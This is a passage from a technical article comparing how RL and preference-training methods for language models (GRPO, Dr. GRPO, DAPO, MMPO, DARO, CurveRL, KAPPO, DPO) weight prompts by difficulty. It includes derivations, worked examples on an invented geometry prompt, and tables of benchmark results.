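| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% | 52.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7% | 27.1% | 24.9% | 25.8% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

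All nine averages rose, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and so did the corresponding averages on two programming benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model and GRPO, scores rose 3.4 points on the hardest MATH500 problems and barely changed on easier ones. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of the bias, but extra weight on hard prompts could produce the same pattern in an unbiased algorithm.

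Another experiment in the paper tests how much the running estimate of the current policy's accuracy contributes. With C fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for the whole run, the same model averaged 48.1%, 47.8% and 48.0%, compared with 46.5% for plain GRPO and 48.7% when C followed the running estimate. A constant that was not estimated from any policy therefore produced more than half of the gain over plain GRPO.

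The bias would matter more if a trainer used the pass rates for something other than a baseline, such as weighting prompts by difficulty. A system that recorded results only from mixed groups would store about 0.176 for a prompt with a success probability of 0.10. A baseline that is too high by 0.076 adds a little noise, but a difficulty weight computed from the same number would change how much the prompt counts in the average update.

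## Whether the choice matters for difficulty weights

An error in a difficulty weight doesn't cancel in the average update. The choice of policy matters even without errors, because the same formula gives one training objective if the trainer keeps recomputing the weight from the current policy (a live weight) and another if the trainer computes it once from a fixed policy (a frozen weight).

### Live and frozen weights

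Take the weight w(p) = 2(1 − p), which gives hard prompts more influence. If p is the current policy's success probability, the average update for a prompt is w(p)·∇p. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function F(p) whose derivative is w:

F(p) = 2p − p² = 1 − (1 − p)².

This is pass@2, the probability that at least one of two attempts is correct. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng give the general weight for pass@K as K(1 − p)^(K−1) in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). They also prove that, with very large groups, any update that scales correct and incorrect rollouts by functions of the pass rate follows the gradient of some F of this kind.

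If the trainer computes each prompt's weight once, from the reference policy, and stores it as a constant c, the update c·∇p is the gradient of c·p. Over the whole dataset, training then maximises a weighted sum of single-attempt success probabilities instead of pass@2.

On the invented geometry prompt, both weights start at 1.8 because the reference policy's success probability is 0.10. The live weight falls to 1.2 when the current policy's success probability reaches 0.40, and to 0.2 when it reaches 0.90. The frozen weight stays at 1.8, so it ends up nine times as large as the live weight on a prompt that the model has nearly mastered.

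Both objectives are highest when the model always succeeds, so on a single prompt they differ mainly in speed. They lead to different models when raising success on one prompt limits success on another. Suppose the reference policy solves a second prompt half the time, which gives it a frozen weight of 1.0, and the model can raise the two success probabilities only until they add up to 1.2. The live objective is highest at 0.6 for each prompt. The frozen objective is highest at 1.0 for the geometry prompt and 0.2 for the second, down from 0.5. The average success probability is 0.6 either way, but average pass@2 is 0.84 with the live weight and 0.68 with the frozen one.

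A frozen weight doesn't have to come from the reference policy. KAPPO, a preference-training method, evaluates a fixed weight at the optimal policy.

Trainers can also weight prompts by sampling some more often than others. *Kimi k1.5* samples problems in proportion to 1 − p, which on average has the same effect as applying half the pass@2 weight, if nothing else in the update depends on p. Sampling rates that stay fixed throughout training would act as frozen weights.

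### The weight hidden in GRPO

In very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amounts to a difficulty weight of 1/√(p(1−p)). The standard deviation is the same for every rollout on the prompt, so we can take it outside the average:

E[ (r − p)/√(p(1−p)) · ∇ log π_θ ] = ∇p / √(p(1−p)).

This weight is the derivative of 2·arcsin√p, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues identify as GRPO's objective when the model makes one update per batch. Davis and Recht reached the same result independently.

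On this scale, raising a success probability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.64 to the objective, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.20. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 also adds 0.64, so the last 0.1 on an easy prompt counts as much as the first 0.1 on a hard one.

GRPO's weight changes during training because the trainer computes a new standard deviation for every group. For the invented prompt, the weight falls from 3.3 at the start to 2.0 at a success probability of 0.40, then rises back to 3.3 at 0.90. If the trainer divided by the reference policy's standard deviation instead, the weight would stay at 3.3.

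Freezing some weights changes the outcome even for a single prompt. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding a bonus λ·H(p) to GRPO's objective, where H is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome and is highest at p = 0.5. The bonus adds −λ·log(p/(1−p)) to the weight. With λ = 2 and a weight that follows the current policy's success probability, the objective has its maximum at a success probability of about 0.76, so training keeps some wrong answers by design. If the trainer instead computed the weight once, from the reference policy's success probability of 0.10, the weight would stay at 7.7 and push the success probability towards 1.

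### What small groups do to the weight

GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1−p)) grows without limit as p approaches 0, but real groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a group of any size. If k of G rollouts are correct, GRPO's update is exactly

g = σ·( s₊ − s₋ ), with σ = √( k(G−k) ) / G.

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π_θ over the correct rollouts, and s₋ is the average over the incorrect ones. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, σ, and the resulting update is proportional to σ.

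Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu and colleagues, omits the division by σ, so its update is σ²·(s₊ − s₋). When one rollout in eight is correct, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. When four are correct, σ is 0.50 and σ² is 0.25. DAPO keeps the division and replaces groups whose σ is 0. This replacement changes only the overall scale of the average update, so DAPO's objective is still GRPO's.

In a model with a single weight per prompt, the average size of GRPO's update is approximately

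√(p(1−p)) · ( 1 − 1/(8Gp(1−p)) ).

The second factor is the correction for finite groups. It works well for prompts of medium difficulty but understates the loss for very easy or very hard ones. With eight rollouts at p = 0.05, it gives 67% of the large-group value, while the exact figure is 54%. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05.

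The exact difficulty weight follows from the same identity, since the average of s₊ − s₋ is ∇p/(p(1−p)). The table lists this weight for groups of eight, along with the size of the update in the single-weight model, where ∇p = p(1−p).

| Success probability | GRPO weight, very large groups | GRPO weight, groups of 8 | GRPO update size, groups of 8 | Dr. GRPO weight, groups of 8 | Dr. GRPO update size, groups of 8 |
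|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 0.875 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 0.875 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.46 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 0.875 | 0.08 |

With eight rollouts, GRPO's weight never exceeds √7 (about 2.65), the advantage of a single correct answer among eight. The hardest prompts therefore get at most about 40% more weight than a prompt at 0.5. Dr. GRPO weights all prompts equally, so its objective is the average success probability.

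### Two meanings of favouring a prompt

Researchers disagree about which prompts GRPO favours, partly because they measure different things. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as emphasising prompts with very low or very high pass rates, referring to the weight, which measures how much a given improvement in success probability adds to the objective. Bay and Yearick write that evenly split groups teach the most, referring to the size of the update. Both are right. In the table, GRPO's weight is lowest at p = 0.5, but its update is largest there because success probability responds most strongly to training in the middle of the range.

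Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) add a third measure in *DARO*. They set GRPO's weight to 1 for every prompt, give Dr. GRPO's as proportional to √(p(1−p)), and conclude that Dr. GRPO prioritises medium prompts. This is true relative to GRPO, but Dr. GRPO weights all difficulties equally when the weight is measured by the improvement in success probability.

When prompts compete, the weight better predicts which ones the model will do worse on. The update size better predicts which prompts shape the next training step, but in a real language model it also depends on how much the gradients of correct and incorrect answers differ, which can't be determined from pass rates.

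Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using real pass rates from 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would account for 24.7% of the total update size under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

The same simulation followed 6,000 prompts for 150 steps. The quarter that was hardest at the start reached an average success probability of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. However, each simulated prompt had its own weight, so improving on one prompt never made another worse. GRPO's updates are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at every success probability, so part of its lead could come from faster learning overall if both methods used the same learning rate. A simulated DAPO was faster still, but unlike the real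 one, it gave hard prompts extra weight by redrawing each prompt's group until it contained both successes and failures.

### When the weight comes from the previous policy

Most training falls between the live and frozen cases. The weight stays fixed while the trainer updates the model on one batch, then changes with the next. Mroueh analyses an idealised version in which each round finds the exact optimum. The trainer computes GRPO's advantages from the previous policy's success probability, then finds the policy that maximises the average advantage minus the KL penalty. For each prompt, the result is

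log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / ( β·√( p_(n−1)·(1 − p_(n−1)) ) ),

where log-odds(p) = log( p/(1−p) ), p_ref is the reference policy's success probability and p_n is the success probability after round n. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

With p_ref = 0.10 and β = 1, the success probability rises from 0.10 to 0.76 in the first round, then falls to 0.53 and settles at 0.45 as the weight is refreshed. The first round uses the reference policy's weight of 3.3, so permanently freezing that weight would keep the success probability at 0.76. At 0.45, the previous and current policies give the same weight, so the live objective, 2·arcsin√p minus the KL penalty, has a local maximum there.

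Mroueh proves that if the reference policy's success probability is strictly between 0 and 1, any fixed point of this recurrence is higher than that probability. The reference policy and β determine where the fixed points are, but a prompt can have several. The invented prompt has another one close to 1. With β = 0.5, the first round takes the prompt's success probability to 0.99, and later rounds take it almost to 1.

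Using the previous policy's weight can also stop the sequence from settling. A fixed point p* attracts nearby values if, ignoring the small constant,

β > |2p* − 1| / ( 2√( p*(1−p*) ) ).

In one of Mroueh's examples, p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5. The first weight is very large and raises the success probability to 0.35. The next weight is so small that the KL penalty pulls the probability back to 0.0015, and the cycle starts again with a jump to 0.14.

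To test the theory, Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems with β = 0.1 and ten updates per batch. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. On a few sampled questions, success rates quickly approached 1 or oscillated, but they barely changed on questions that the reference policy never solved. The average distance to the predicted fixed points shrank but didn't reach zero, and Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to statistical and computational errors. This is a weak test of the intermediate fixed points, because at β = 0.1 the recurrence drives the success rate to nearly 1 on almost any question that the model can solve at all.

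### Choosing the objective first

Since every live weight corresponds to an objective, developers can start with an objective and derive the weight. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, do this with Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), which minimises the expected number of attempts until the first correct answer. The count stops at T + 1 attempts. With f = 1 − p for the current policy's failure probability, the expected count is

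1 + f + f² + … + f^T,

and the weight is 1 + 2f + 3f² + … + T·f^(T−1).

Zhang and colleagues use T = 4. On the invented prompt, the expected number of attempts falls from 4.1 at the start to 2.3 at a success probability of 0.40 and 1.1 at 0.90. The table compares the weight with several others, including the one from MaxRL, a method by Tajwar and colleagues that maximises the average logarithm of the success probability.

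| Objective with a live weight | Weight at p = 0.10 | Weight at p = 0.40 | Weight at p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Pass@4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
| 2·arcsin√p (GRPO, large groups) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| log p (MaxRL) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Fewest attempts, T = 4 (MMPO) | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

If the trainer froze any of these weights at its value under the reference policy, the invented prompt would keep its first-column value for the whole run. Freezing would lose the most information for pass@4, whose live weight falls by a factor of more than 700 as the success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.90. MMPO's live weight never falls below 1, so the model still learns from easy prompts. Zhang and colleagues prove that MMPO gives harder prompts less relative weight than pass@T does, and expect this to protect single-attempt accuracy.

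A live weight must still be estimated from a small sample. MMPO uses the same eight rollouts that supply the baseline, and prompts without a correct rollout contribute nothing. At p = 0.10, the average weight is about 5.8 instead of 8.1. Zhang and colleagues derive an unbiased alternative that computes each rollout's weight from the other seven, but their main experiments use the simpler estimate.

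They trained two Qwen3 base models on 7,500 problems from MATH and averaged accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Pass@3 training | MaxRL | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.9% | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.0% | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.6% |

MMPO scored 0.8 and 2.6 points higher than GRPO on the two model sizes. On the larger model, the gap grew to 4.0 points when success meant at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The MMPO and GRPO models solved about the same number of problems on the first rollout, but the MMPO model left more than 30 fewer unsolved after 16. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen using the test benchmarks themselves, which inflates the scores and makes small differences less reliable.

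Accuracy was highest at T = 4 and dropped substantially at larger T. Zhang and colleagues suggest that eight rollouts are too few to estimate the higher powers of f. If so, the best live weight depends partly on how precisely the trainer can measure the current policy.

### Learning the weight during training

Difficulty-Aware Reweighting Policy Optimization (DARO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, has no fixed weight formula. It keeps a trainable weight w_μ for each pass rate μ from one in eight to seven in eight, and minimises

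Σ ( w_μ·L_μ − ln w_μ ),

where L_μ is the GRPO loss on prompts with that pass rate. For a given loss, the best weight is w_μ = 1/L_μ, which makes the weighted loss equal at every pass rate. Zhou and colleagues wanted this balance because they found that, throughout GRPO training, the loss at one pass rate was much higher than at the others.

The size of the loss is a doubtful measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt, though. At the first update on a batch, the loss is minus the average advantage, with longer answers counting for more. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all answers had the same length, the loss would be zero at every pass rate, even though the gradient would not be. DARO's weights therefore partly reflect how much longer incorrect answers are than correct ones.

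The weights also change slowly. Their learning rate is 0.001, and the optimiser moves a parameter by at most roughly that much per update. The 600 or so updates in a run can therefore shift each weight by only about 0.6, so the weights may never reach the intended balance.

DARO nevertheless had the highest average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for all three models.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | DARO |
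|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 48.6% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

DAPO is the fairest comparison because it also discards uniform groups, and DARO beat it by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The results suggest that GRPO's hidden weight matters little in practice. Dr. GRPO, which removes it, scored within a point of GRPO on every model, although the two methods also treat answer length differently.

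### Weighting by rank

CurveRL, the method of Sun and colleagues, weights a prompt by how its pass rate compares with those of other prompts. The weight is

w(p) = f(p) / F(p),

where F(p) is the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of at most p, and f(p) is the density of pass rates around p. The corresponding objective is the average of log F(p). A prompt gets more weight if few prompts are harder and if many have similar pass rates.

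Suppose three of eight rollouts on the geometry prompt are correct. Early in training, 15% of recent prompts have that pass rate and 75% have that rate or lower, so the weight is proportional to 15/75 = 0.20. Later, when most prompts have become easier, the figures are 10% and 20%, and the weight is proportional to 10/20 = 0.50. The prompt has the same pass rate as before, but is now among the hardest of the recent prompts.

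This objective can't be completely live. If F always described the current policy, the prompts' ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 however capable the model was. The average of log F(p) would then be −1 for every model, and training would have nothing to improve. Similarly, when a teacher grades on a curve, the average grade stays the same even if every student learns more. CurveRL therefore takes F from the pass rates of the last ten steps and holds it fixed during each update, while p comes from the current policy.

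Sun and colleagues argue that weights based on p alone barely distinguish between prompts when most success probabilities are close to 0. This is true of the pass@2 weight, but MaxRL's weight of 1/p is ten times as large at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.01. The small number of rollouts prevents a trainer from distinguishing these prompts. Ranking doesn't solve that problem, because CurveRL computes the ranks from the same groups of eight rollouts.

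In their experiments, the two Qwen3 base models trained on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, and only the weighting rule differed between methods. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@64 is the chance of at least one correct answer in 64.

| Method | 1.7B model: pass@1 | 1.7B model: pass@64 | 4B model: pass@1 | 4B model: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
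| Before training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

CurveRL beat GRPO by only 1.0 and 1.6 points on single attempts but by 7.3 and 9.7 points on pass@64, as one would expect from a weighting rule that moves training towards hard prompts. The ranking of the other methods is less consistent across experiments. MaxRL beat GRPO here at both model sizes but did worse than GRPO in the MMPO experiments, which used different training data and benchmarks.

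Sun and colleagues also tested how old the pass rates behind F can be, using the smaller model and a slightly different set of five benchmarks. With pass rates from the last step only, pass@1 was 20.5% and pass@64 was 42.3%. With ten steps, they were 20.8% and 44.5%, and with 50 steps, they were 19.4% and 42.5%. A single step supplies at most 256 pass rates, so the estimate of F is noisy, while a 50-step window includes many results from a weaker model. Some lag was harmless or even useful here because it came with a larger sample. However, the test varied only the age of the pass rates used for the ranking, and each prompt's own pass rate was always up to date.

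## Whether the choice matters in preference losses

Ordinary DPO has no hidden difficulty weight, unlike GRPO. It compares the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term they share, β log Z(x), cancels. DPO therefore doesn't need this term, which is the optimal value that A*-PO has to estimate for every prompt from the reference policy's success probability.

The gradient has no difficulty term either. If m is the difference between the two implied rewards, a pair moves the weights along

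β · ( 1 − σ(m) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so m = 0 and the multiplier is β/2 for every pair, however hard the prompt. Difficulty can still affect training through the data, because the policy that generates the answers determines which prompts yield pairs.

### How many pairs a prompt supplies

If a policy with success probability p writes two answers, exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1−p). For the invented prompt, this probability depends heavily on which policy writes the answers.

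| Policy that writes the answers | Success probability | Two answers form a pair | Eight answers contain a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 18% | 57% |
| Current policy, partway through training | 0.40 | 48% | 98% |
| External model | 0.85 | 26% | 73% |

The success probability affects how often a pair appears, but not what is in it. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use Bayes' rule to derive the distributions of a policy's successes and failures. When a program can check every answer with certainty, these are π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x)/p for correct answers and π⁻(y|x) = π(y|x)/(1−p) for incorrect ones. The chance of drawing a particular correct answer and a particular incorrect one, in either order, is therefore

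2 · π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) = 2p(1−p) · π⁺(y_w|x) · π⁻(y_l|x).

Suppose the reference policy gives one correct derivation with probability 0.075 and another with probability 0.025, and later in training these probabilities rise to 0.30 and 0.10. If the incorrect answers also keep their proportions, the later policy produces more than twice as many pairs, but the more common derivation is still the preferred answer in three quarters of them. The optimal policy under a KL penalty behaves this way because it multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor. Real training also changes the proportions, and therefore what the pairs contain, but we can't determine how from the success probability alone.

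The number of pairs each prompt contributes acts as a difficulty weight. If the reference policy wrote the answers, then at the first update the average of ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) is ∇p/(p(1−p)), where p is the success rate on prompt x. Bay and Yearick use the same identity for GRPO. Comparing two random answers and skipping ties multiplies this average by 2p(1−p), the chance that the answers aren't tied, and the loss multiplies it by β/2. The result is β∇p, which gives prompts of every difficulty the same weight.

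If a trainer keeps sampling until each prompt has exactly one pair, the factor 2p(1−p) disappears and the weight is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), which is 11.1 at p = 0.10 and 4.0 at p = 0.50. The update then follows the gradient of the log-odds of success instead of the gradient of the success probability. Sampling eight answers and keeping one pair, if there is one, falls between these two methods, with about 1.6 times as much weight at 0.10 as at 0.50. All three methods use the same DPO loss.

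### KAPPO and the pass@k optimum

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAPPO, short for @k Adaptive Pressure for Policy Optimization, which deliberately puts difficulty into the loss. Sharpening happens when training concentrates a model's probability on solutions it already gives often. This raises single-attempt accuracy but can reduce the number of problems the model solves when given many attempts.

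KAPPO replaces the expected reward with pass@k. For each prompt, the objective is

1 − (1 − p)^k − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The slope of pass@k is the difficulty weight k(1−p)^(k−1). At the optimum it is a fixed number for each prompt, and it multiplies the reward. The best policy therefore has the same form as the ordinary optimal policy, with a separate penalty strength for each prompt in place of β:

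β_eff(x) = β / ( k(1−p*)^(k−1) ).

Here p* is the success probability of the very policy we are looking for. To find it, we add up the probabilities of all correct answers and take the log-odds, which leaves an equation with one unknown:

k(1−p*)^(k−1) = β · [ log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p_ref) ].

As p* rises, the left side falls (for k above 1) and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which lies above the reference policy's success probability p_ref. If p_ref is exactly 0 or 1, the best policy is the reference policy.

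With k = 2 and β = 0.5, the solution for the invented prompt (p_ref = 0.10) is p* ≈ 0.475, with β_eff ≈ 0.48. For a prompt with p_ref = 0.90, it is p* ≈ 0.924, with β_eff ≈ 3.3. The ordinary objective with the same β would take the two prompts to 0.45 and 0.985. Training for pass@2 therefore helps the hard prompt only slightly. Its main effect here is to limit improvement on the easy prompt, which fails 7.6% of the time instead of 1.5%.

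### Whose success probability sets the coefficient

Putting the measured reference probability straight into the formula for β_eff is simpler but wrong, and gives 0.28 for the hard prompt and 2.5 for the easy one. The mistake is harmless on the easy prompt, where the best policy then succeeds with probability 0.931 instead of 0.924, but it matters a great deal on the hard prompt. The table shows where the ordinary objective would take the invented prompt if the trainer fixed β_eff using each policy's success probability.

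| Policy used in the formula | Its success probability | β_eff | Success probability at the resulting optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Current policy, partway through training | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Optimal policy for pass@2 | 0.475 | 0.48 | 0.475 |
| External model | 0.85 | 1.67 | 0.17 |

A frozen weight reaches the pass@2 optimum only if the trainer computes it at p*, the optimal policy's success probability. A live weight would reach the same point by changing during training. This is the clearest case so far in which the optimal policy's success probability is the right one to use, even though the trainer has to measure the reference policy to find it.

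The trainer can get the same optimum by leaving β unchanged and multiplying the reward by k(1−p*)^(k−1), as KAPPO does with A*-PO. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this multiplier if it were applied to the rewards, so Matrenok and colleagues propose applying it after the division. With partial-credit rewards, no single β_eff per prompt reproduces the optimum, and the rewards themselves need a nonlinear transformation.

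### The @k-DPO loss

For preference pairs, KAPPO changes only the coefficient in the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β_eff(x) · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

Before training, the reference policy answers every prompt 30 times. The trainer estimates p_ref from the results, solves for p* and stores β_eff. During training, the current policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the best and worst become a pair. If all eight earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing.

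The equation for p* gives an ideal end point, but training on the loss doesn't necessarily end there. DPO's derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which an answer with reward 1 would beat an answer with reward 0 only 73% of the time. In these pairs the correct answer always wins, so the loss can keep falling as the model moves past p*. Where the model ends up then depends partly on how long it is trained.

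The coefficient also changes the speed of learning, in the opposite direction to the one intended. At the start, the push on a pair is proportional to β_eff, so in the worked example the easy prompt gets a push about seven times as strong as the hard one. The push on the easy prompt fades sooner, though, and the hard prompt gets the stronger push once the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's reaches about 2.3 times its starting value.

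With the experiments' settings, this problem is most serious for the hardest prompts. Matrenok and colleagues tried base values of β from 0.0001 to 0.0005, far below 0.5. They also capped β_eff at 2 and added half a failure to each count, so that a prompt solved in all 30 attempts wouldn't get an infinite coefficient. Their procedure gives the following values for k = 2 and β = 0.0002.

| Correct reference answers out of 30 | β_eff |
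|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.14 |
| 27 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.26 |

Among prompts with at least one success, the coefficient varies by less than a factor of three. A prompt with none gets a coefficient about a thousand times smaller. A reference policy with a success probability of 0.10 fails all 30 attempts 4% of the time, and one with a success probability of 0.01 does so 74% of the time. In theory, the smaller coefficient gives the model the most freedom to improve because it makes the penalty weakest, but in the DPO loss it also makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller. If the model later solves such a prompt, it will learn almost nothing from the pair. The A*-PO version avoids this by doubling the reward on these prompts.

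### Results on AIME 2026 and MATH

Matrenok and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, then tested them on AIME 2026, which appeared after both models. For both models, ordinary DPO gained most when there were few attempts per problem, but training with k = 2 overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The A*-PO versions showed the same pattern, usually with some loss of single-attempt accuracy compared with k = 1.

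These results fit the theory, but they don't show that adapting to difficulty caused the improvement. For ordinary DPO, the researchers tried β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. By the calculation above, @2-DPO used coefficients of about 0.1 to 0.26 on most prompts, which is a much stronger penalty overall. A stronger penalty can preserve variety without any adjustment for difficulty, and a DPO run with a constant β of about 0.15 would have tested whether that explains the improvement. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so one more solved problem adds over three points.

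The A*-PO version was compared with PKPO on the hardest level of MATH. PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, optimises pass@k directly and needs at least k new answers per prompt.

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before training | 37.4% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| OLMo, KAPPO, k = 2 | 65.3% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| OLMo, PKPO, k = 2 | 66.1% | 77.4% | 84.7% | 92.5% |
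| OLMo, KAPPO, k = 4 | 64.5% | 76.5% | 84.4% | 92.5% |
| OLMo, PKPO, k = 4 | 64.3% | 76.2% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.9% | 38.3% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen, KAPPO, k = 2 | 57.3% | 70.5% | 79.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen, PKPO, k = 2 | 59.9% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen, KAPPO, k = 4 | 57.2% | 70.1% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen, PKPO, k = 4 | 57.9% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods scored within half a point of each other at the number of attempts each run was trained for. So a fixed number from the reference policy can replace fresh groups of answers. But raising k from 2 to 4 barely changed KAPPO's results, and with Qwen it slightly lowered pass@16. The researchers also used these problems to select checkpoints, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

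Measuring the reference policy took about half an hour, or 4–5% of the 10–12 hours for one training run. It required generating 225,000 answers, more than the 128,000 that the A*-PO version generated in 1,000 training steps. When these answers are counted, a single run with k = 2 needs more than PKPO's 256,000. The measurement still adds little time because, as with BASIS, generation is fast and later runs can reuse the results.

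The stored estimates are least precise for hard prompts. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimated p* is 0.12 when p_ref = 0.10 and 0.03 when p_ref = 0.50. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that using 30 answers for every prompt is a limitation. Using more of them for hard prompts would help, but it wouldn't fix the coefficients of the easiest prompts, where the cap can keep β_eff below its correct value however many answers the trainer collects.

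### Hard prompts in self-play training

KAPPO is meant to direct training towards hard prompts, but Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found that DPO did better without hard prompts. They studied open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. For each prompt, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rated ten answers from the policy they were about to train. A lower average score meant a harder prompt. With a right-or-wrong reward, this average would be the policy's pass rate.

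The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has more than 61,000. The policy wrote five answers to each, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The researchers trained one model on the hardest quarter of the prompts and three others on random samples of the same size from the rest. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions.

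| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still improved every model, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. For these two models, removing the hardest quarter of the full dataset also slightly raised the final score. Hard prompts helped Llama, the strongest of the three, almost as much as easier ones did, which suggests that the harm depends on the policy as well as the prompt.

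Three attempts to make the hard prompts useful failed with Tulu. Training on the full dataset gave a win rate of 34.4% in random order and 33.8% when going from easy prompts to hard ones. Choosing the preferred answer from 20 samples instead of five, for the hard prompts only, gave 33.2% or 33.6%, depending on how many prompts counted as hard. Taking preferred answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.4% in one setting and only 26.1% in the other. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit is the model's capacity, not the quality of the preferred answers. The results with the larger model's answers are weaker evidence for this, because the model being trained may rarely write similar answers.

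Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts worked better. Tulu's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%, and Mistral's rose from 29.2% with the full dataset to 31.4%. However, AlpacaEval 2 scores peaked when 30% of prompts were kept, so that benchmark favours this setting. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, the gains over the full dataset were 1.3 and 1.9 points.

The choice of policy partly changed which prompts counted as hard. The rankings for Tulu and Llama had a correlation of 0.68, and the two models shared over 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in their hardest quarters. Replacing the reward model while keeping the policy gave a similar correlation, 0.72. For open-ended prompts, the choice of scorer therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice of policy.

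Unlike checked answers, a reward model's scores may also not be comparable across prompts. If the model was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores wouldn't change its predictions, for the same reason that log Z(x) cancels in DPO. Such training therefore doesn't determine whether an average of 5 on one prompt is better than an average of 3 on another. The difficulty measure isn't arbitrary, since it agreed with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings in more than 85% of a sample of 800 prompts, but some prompts may seem hard only because the reward model gives low scores on their topics.

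### Preference variance as a rival measure

A measure based on differences between answers avoids this problem. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They draw pairs of answers from a policy, compute the probability that the first is better than the second, and take the variance of that probability. A prompt whose answers are all about equally good has a variance near 0, and the maximum is 0.25.

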